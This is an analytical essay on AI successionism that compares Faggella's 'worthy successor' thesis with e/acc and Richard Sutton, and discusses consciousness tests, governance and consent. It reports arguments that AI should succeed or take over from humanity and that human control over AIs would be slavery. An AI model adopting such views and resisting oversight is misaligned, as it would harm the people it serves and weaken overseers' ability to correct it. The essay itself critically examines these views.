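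Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a better method in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They worked out what several scientific theories of consciousness would each require of a machine, and listed 14 "indicator properties" for assessors to look for in its design. They found no strong candidate among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method rests on the working assumption that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness.

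The neuroscientist Anil Seth challenges this assumption in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He therefore thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If he is right, a digital successor could have all 14 properties and feel nothing. His view would also give Faggella a scientific reason for linking consciousness with autopoiesis, since a machine that truly produced itself would be a better candidate for consciousness than an ordinary computer.

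Others dispute the connection. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a largely sympathetic response from Meditations on Digital Minds, calls Seth's article probably the most developed case for this approach, which the writer had previously found poorly motivated. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel does not see why consciousness should require autopoiesis. He adds that developers could design standard AI systems to be autopoietic in a minimal sense. If so, a machine could easily meet that requirement without this helping anyone tell whether it could feel.

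Even a good test for consciousness would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose a test gave the right answer nine times in ten, for both conscious and unconscious machines, and 10 of every 100 advanced machines were conscious. The test would correctly identify 9 of those 10, but it would also wrongly pass 9 of the other 90. A machine that passed would therefore have an even chance of being unconscious. Real assessors are in a worse position because they have no machine they know to be conscious, so they can't measure how often a test is right.

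An even chance that a machine is conscious is a good reason to treat it kindly, since people could change course later if it turned out to feel nothing, but it is not nearly enough to justify a handover that nobody can undo. Nick Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of losing humanity's long-term future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By this reasoning, someone who cares about the flame of consciousness as much as Faggella does should be very willing to wait for a better science of consciousness. But Faggella doubts there is much time. When Koetsier looked forward to the next 5 to 30 years, Faggella replied that people might have only two or three.

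He did suggest a partial answer to the problem of verification. He told Koetsier that brain-computer interfaces would bring developers "closer to the neurons", which might help ensure that advanced AI is conscious to some degree. Seth's view supports this, since it makes consciousness more plausible in brain-like systems. A person connected to a machine could also describe what the combined mind was like, though the person's own brain might be producing all of the experience. And if Alexander's chess example is a good guide, developers would stop using neurons once machines worked better without them. Nobody could then tell whether consciousness had continued in the machine or ended with the neurons.

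## How does the thesis differ from accelerationism?

Accelerationists want people to develop AI quickly, while successionists want AI to succeed humanity, and a person can hold either view without the other. The investor Marc Andreessen favours rapid progress, but in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023) he described AI as code that people build, own and control. Faggella wants a posthuman successor but has called the present race to build AGI reckless. The two views are easy to confuse because some prominent opponents of controls on AI also hope for a posthuman future. They include the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) and the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

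### What e/acc takes from physics

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computers and later founded the AI hardware company Extropic, helped start e/acc in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. According to *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)* (Prisco, 2024), written by a supporter, the movement's message is that people must develop ever more powerful AI at full speed, even recklessly, because this reflects the will of the universe.

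Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue for this duty in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a supply of energy tends to settle into forms that absorb and use up that energy well. Living things do this by feeding and reproducing. Intelligence helps them find new sources of energy, and capitalism moves resources towards the organisations that find the most. The two founders conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and converts it to entropy, and that people should speed this up.

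The physics is sound, but it doesn't support this conclusion. The result behind the word "exponentially" compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces, and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces 10k of entropy is about 22,000 times more likely to run forwards than backwards. This is why a glass shatters but the pieces never reassemble. The formula gives the odds of a process running forwards rather than backwards, not the odds of a future full of AI rather than one without it. England has tried to extend the result to rival outcomes, but in his extension other factors can outweigh entropy production.

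Increasing entropy is also a strange goal. The Sun releases as much energy in one second as humanity would use in about 600,000 years, so even a very ambitious civilisation would add little entropy by comparison. One reader of the founders' essay imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because the universe wants her nutrients back.

Their case against regulation is better. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that, roughly, the more a population varies in fitness, the faster natural selection raises its average fitness. By analogy, a society that lets many firms try many things should adapt faster than one that follows a central plan. They also argue that officials have poor information and can't predict how a complex economy will respond to new rules. These arguments often hold for ordinary technologies. But selection works by eliminating failures, which a population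 survives only because each failure is small. If one badly designed AI could take over the world, that single failure would stop everyone else's attempts too.

### Will competition produce a conscious successor?

Faggella could accept much of the founders' essay. Beff Jezos and bayeslord feel no particular allegiance to biology and want to carry "the light of consciousness" to the stars. They also point out that humans would not exist if every earlier species had prevented its descendants from diverging, an argument similar to Faggella's about the horseshoe crab.

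Faggella and accelerationists disagree over whether any successor is acceptable. Accelerationism's two founders see no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning a powerful mind that feels nothing, because they expect conscious minds to outcompete it. That would leave Faggella with much less to worry about, but if they are wrong, competition could fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing.

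The founders offer little evidence for their prediction. They suggest that consciousness appears once a mind is large and complex enough. Evolution may well have produced consciousness because it was useful to animals, but engineers often find other ways to do what animals do. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and chess engines beat every human player without, as far as anyone knows, being conscious. Faggella's position is safer because he treats consciousness as something developers must deliberately secure.

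### Sutton's case for letting AI take over

Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, and won the Turing Award for this work. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus on how the world should be run.
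2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

Sutton included heavily augmented humans among the possible successors, so his conclusion is broader than a takeover by machines. The first step of his argument is the weakest, because people can restrain a technology without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1987, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they did it without a world government. AGI would be harder to restrain because it could bring much more money and military power, and no one has a harmless substitute.

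Sutton also welcomes the outcome. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and asks people to embrace it with courage and pride. He once asked why AI shouldn't become more powerful than people if being smarter made that possible. When a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

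He defends this attitude by comparing AIs to children, saying that no parent would want a button to turn off a child who did something wrong. That is true, but parents supervise children for many years before trusting them with a car, and the police can arrest those who grow up to attack people. The comparison supports giving AIs more freedom as they earn trust, rather than letting the most capable one win.

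Sutton has a stronger argument about how people treat AIs. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it would be unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves. If AIs can suffer, permanent human control could do enormous harm, a worry that a defender of Faggella also raises. But that risk is at least as good a reason to avoid building such AIs until people know how to treat them well.

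How much Faggella disagrees with Sutton depends on which of his own definitions he uses. His older one derives moral value from capability and the ability to survive, which comes close to the view that the more capable should prevail. His later one makes consciousness a separate requirement, which gives him a reason to reject some of the winners that Sutton would accept.

### What Faggella wants people to do

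Faggella warned against an unworthy successor in his 2024 interview with Koetsier. According to WIRED, he called the AGI race reckless at his San Francisco symposium in June 2025 and said that humanity might not be ready for what it was building. He also complained that the heads of the big laboratories used to speak frankly about the danger, but now that their incentives are to compete, they are "racing full bore" to build AGI.

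Faggella has asked guests on his podcast what to do about the race to AGI. In one series, which includes the interview *AGI Competition with Civility and Understanding*, he looks for ways to achieve international cooperation on AGI "while avoiding conflicts and arms races" between the United States and China. In another, on governance, he asks what rules for AGI should achieve and what innovators and regulators should do now. That series includes *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race*, an interview with the AI executive Connor Leahy. An accelerationist would be unlikely to make avoiding an arms race the stated aim of a series. The interview titles are weak evidence of Faggella's own policies, since a host can interview people he disagrees with.

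Sutton, by contrast, urges people to avoid "centralized control based on fear" and to rely on decentralised cooperation, while the founders of e/acc trust markets and competition between jurisdictions. The title of his interview with Faggella, The Trajectory's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024), also conveys how little control he thinks people have to lose.

Faggella's plan requires more control over AI than a ban would. To enforce a ban, governments would only have to stop developers from building certain systems, but to produce a worthy successor they would also have to agree on which qualities matter, and developers would have to build in those qualities and check that they had succeeded. If Beff Jezos and bayeslord are right that nobody can steer a complex civilisation, Faggella's project fails along with the regulations they dislike.

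This is hard to reconcile with Faggella's forecast that people will have little say in humanity's disappearance. He can hold both views if he thinks people can influence which AI comes after them but can't stop one from coming. That would leave people only a short time to act.

### The Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix

Faggella sorts these positions with the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix, a three-by-three grid he presented at the Panama City conference in 2024. One axis is the future a person wants as intelligent systems grow more powerful, and the other is how that person would get there. Wood and Chace, the London Futurists hosts who heard the talk, recommend the grid because it offers far more options than "accelerationists" and "doomers".

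Andreessen occupies one corner of such a grid, since he wants a human future and open competition. Sutton and the founders of e/acc also prefer open competition but welcome a posthuman future. Brad Carson, the former member of Congress who spoke at Faggella's New York symposium, wants a human future and restraint. Faggella, judging by his public statements, belongs in the remaining corner, with a posthuman goal and coordinated methods. People who want to enhance humans without replacing them, or who favour moderate regulation, fit in the middle row and column.

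The grid suggests some unexpected alliances. Carson and Faggella want opposite things for the year 3000, but both could support a treaty next year to slow the race. However, the grid leaves out worthiness, the difference that matters most to Faggella. It puts him in the same column as Sutton, even though he would reject some successors that Sutton would accept.

Faggella expects these disagreements to take over ordinary politics. His "Political Singularity" is the moment when the public realises that the most important political question has become whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers, and if so, under what conditions. He is in favour of creating such an AI under the right conditions, but thinks that nobody should do it yet.

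### Alternatives that stop short of succession

Carson, a former Under Secretary of the Army who now runs the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. In the notes to their interview, Faggella describes Carson's focus as restraint and adds that fear could become a strategic liability in a contest with stakes like those of nuclear deterrence.

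People who want AI to remain a tool can welcome powerful programs that design drugs or check proofs and still ask governments to forbid systems that are general, autonomous and smarter than people. Many governments already forbid human cloning, so there is precedent for leaving a possible technology unbuilt. The main difficulty is that companies will always be tempted to remove human approval, because a tool that waits for it is slower than one that acts alone. Faggella doubts that anyone can keep AI a tool forever, and he may be right, but doing so for 50 years would still give people time to learn more about consciousness and decide what they want.

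Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2026 for handing some decisions to the right kind of AI. This is very different from giving up the future. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates because the banks are better at it, but keep the power to change the law. People could delegate a great deal to AI on the same terms. The risk is that they would come to depend on decisions they no longer understood, and so be unable to use their legal power to take those decisions back. A series of sensible delegations could then lead to the control form of successionism without anyone having chosen it.

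Rules for current systems don't settle which of these futures is best. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models generally puts human oversight first during the present phase of AI development, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Carson, Forethought and even Faggella could accept this reasoning, since it concerns what people can trust now and doesn't depend on any view about permanent control.

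### Does the distinction matter in practice?

Critics often group Faggella with the people he criticises. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* includes him among its examples of successionist thinking and quotes his tweet about "dumb apes forever". Including him is fair as a description of the future he hopes for, but unfair if it implies that he wants laboratories to hurry. In January 2026, Faggella discussed with Wright how successionism and accelerationism compare, so he evidently regards them as separate subjects.

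The defender who reads Faggella as asking what kind of process should govern the future wants people to reflect for a long time first, staying open to answers they haven't yet thought of. Faggella could endorse that reflection, but he has already said a good deal about what he thinks people should conclude.

On paper, the thesis differs from accelerationism by requiring that a successor be conscious. If scientists became confident that digital computers cannot be conscious, Faggella would have to oppose handing the future to any digital AI, however intelligent. Sutton's argument from intelligence and power would be unaffected. The founders of e/acc would have to give up their prediction about zombies, but could keep their thermodynamic argument.

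The distinction may be much weaker inside a laboratory. An engineer who hears that a worthy successor would be wonderful can easily forget the conditions. For the AI company researcher at the New York symposium who would accept human extinction, it was enough that AI had learned from human text, a far lower standard than Faggella's.

The conditions can even become a reason to race. If the first AGI may decide the future, someone who wants it to be worthy has a motive to build it before a less careful rival does. OpenAI's history is similar. Elon Musk has said that his quarrel with Larry Page over "speciesism" was one reason he helped found the company in 2015, and it became a leading competitor in the race. Faggella proposes international coordination to address this problem, and without it his thesis could speed up the race he opposes.

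### Who may decide for everyone?

Even a careful and well-coordinated handover would affect billions of people who never agreed to it. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They warn that the public may miss its chance to shape the decision, because the people building AGI expect to succeed within two to five years.

Surveys regularly find that more Americans are worried than excited about AI. People can fear a technology and still want its benefits, so this doesn't mean they want a ban. Nor does it mean that the Political Singularity has arrived, since voters may care more about rent. But it is very hard to read these results as permission to build a successor, which would also govern countries the surveys don't cover.

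Faggella might reply that no important change has ever had everyone's consent. Nobody held a global vote on the steam engine, and requiring unanimity would let one person block anything. He could add that the successor's countless future minds can't vote, and that it would be selfish for the living to overrule them.

The first reply works only for some decisions. Societies often let majorities decide how to govern, so a large enough majority might legitimately give an AI more political authority, at least if later voters could take it back. But majorities have no right to decide that their neighbours should die, so a plan that caused or risked human extinction would need the agreement of everyone it endangered. This is a serious problem for anyone who holds both forms of successionism, because even an overwhelming vote could justify only part of the transfer of control.

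The appeal to future minds is weaker. If people decide not to create them, they have ignored nobody's vote, whereas people alive today can object, and many do. Anyone could also invent a larger imaginary population to outvote the living on any subject.

Faggella's definition may offer the best way to take consent seriously. As WIRED reported it, a successor is worthy if you would gladly let it take over. That test is easy to pass if "you" means the people invited to a symposium, but if it means everyone who would have to live with the result, a worthy successor needs widespread and informed willingness. An AI that people feared would then fail, however conscious or creative it was. Faggella has not said that he reads the definition this way, but doing so would separate him from accelerationism more clearly than anything in his grid.
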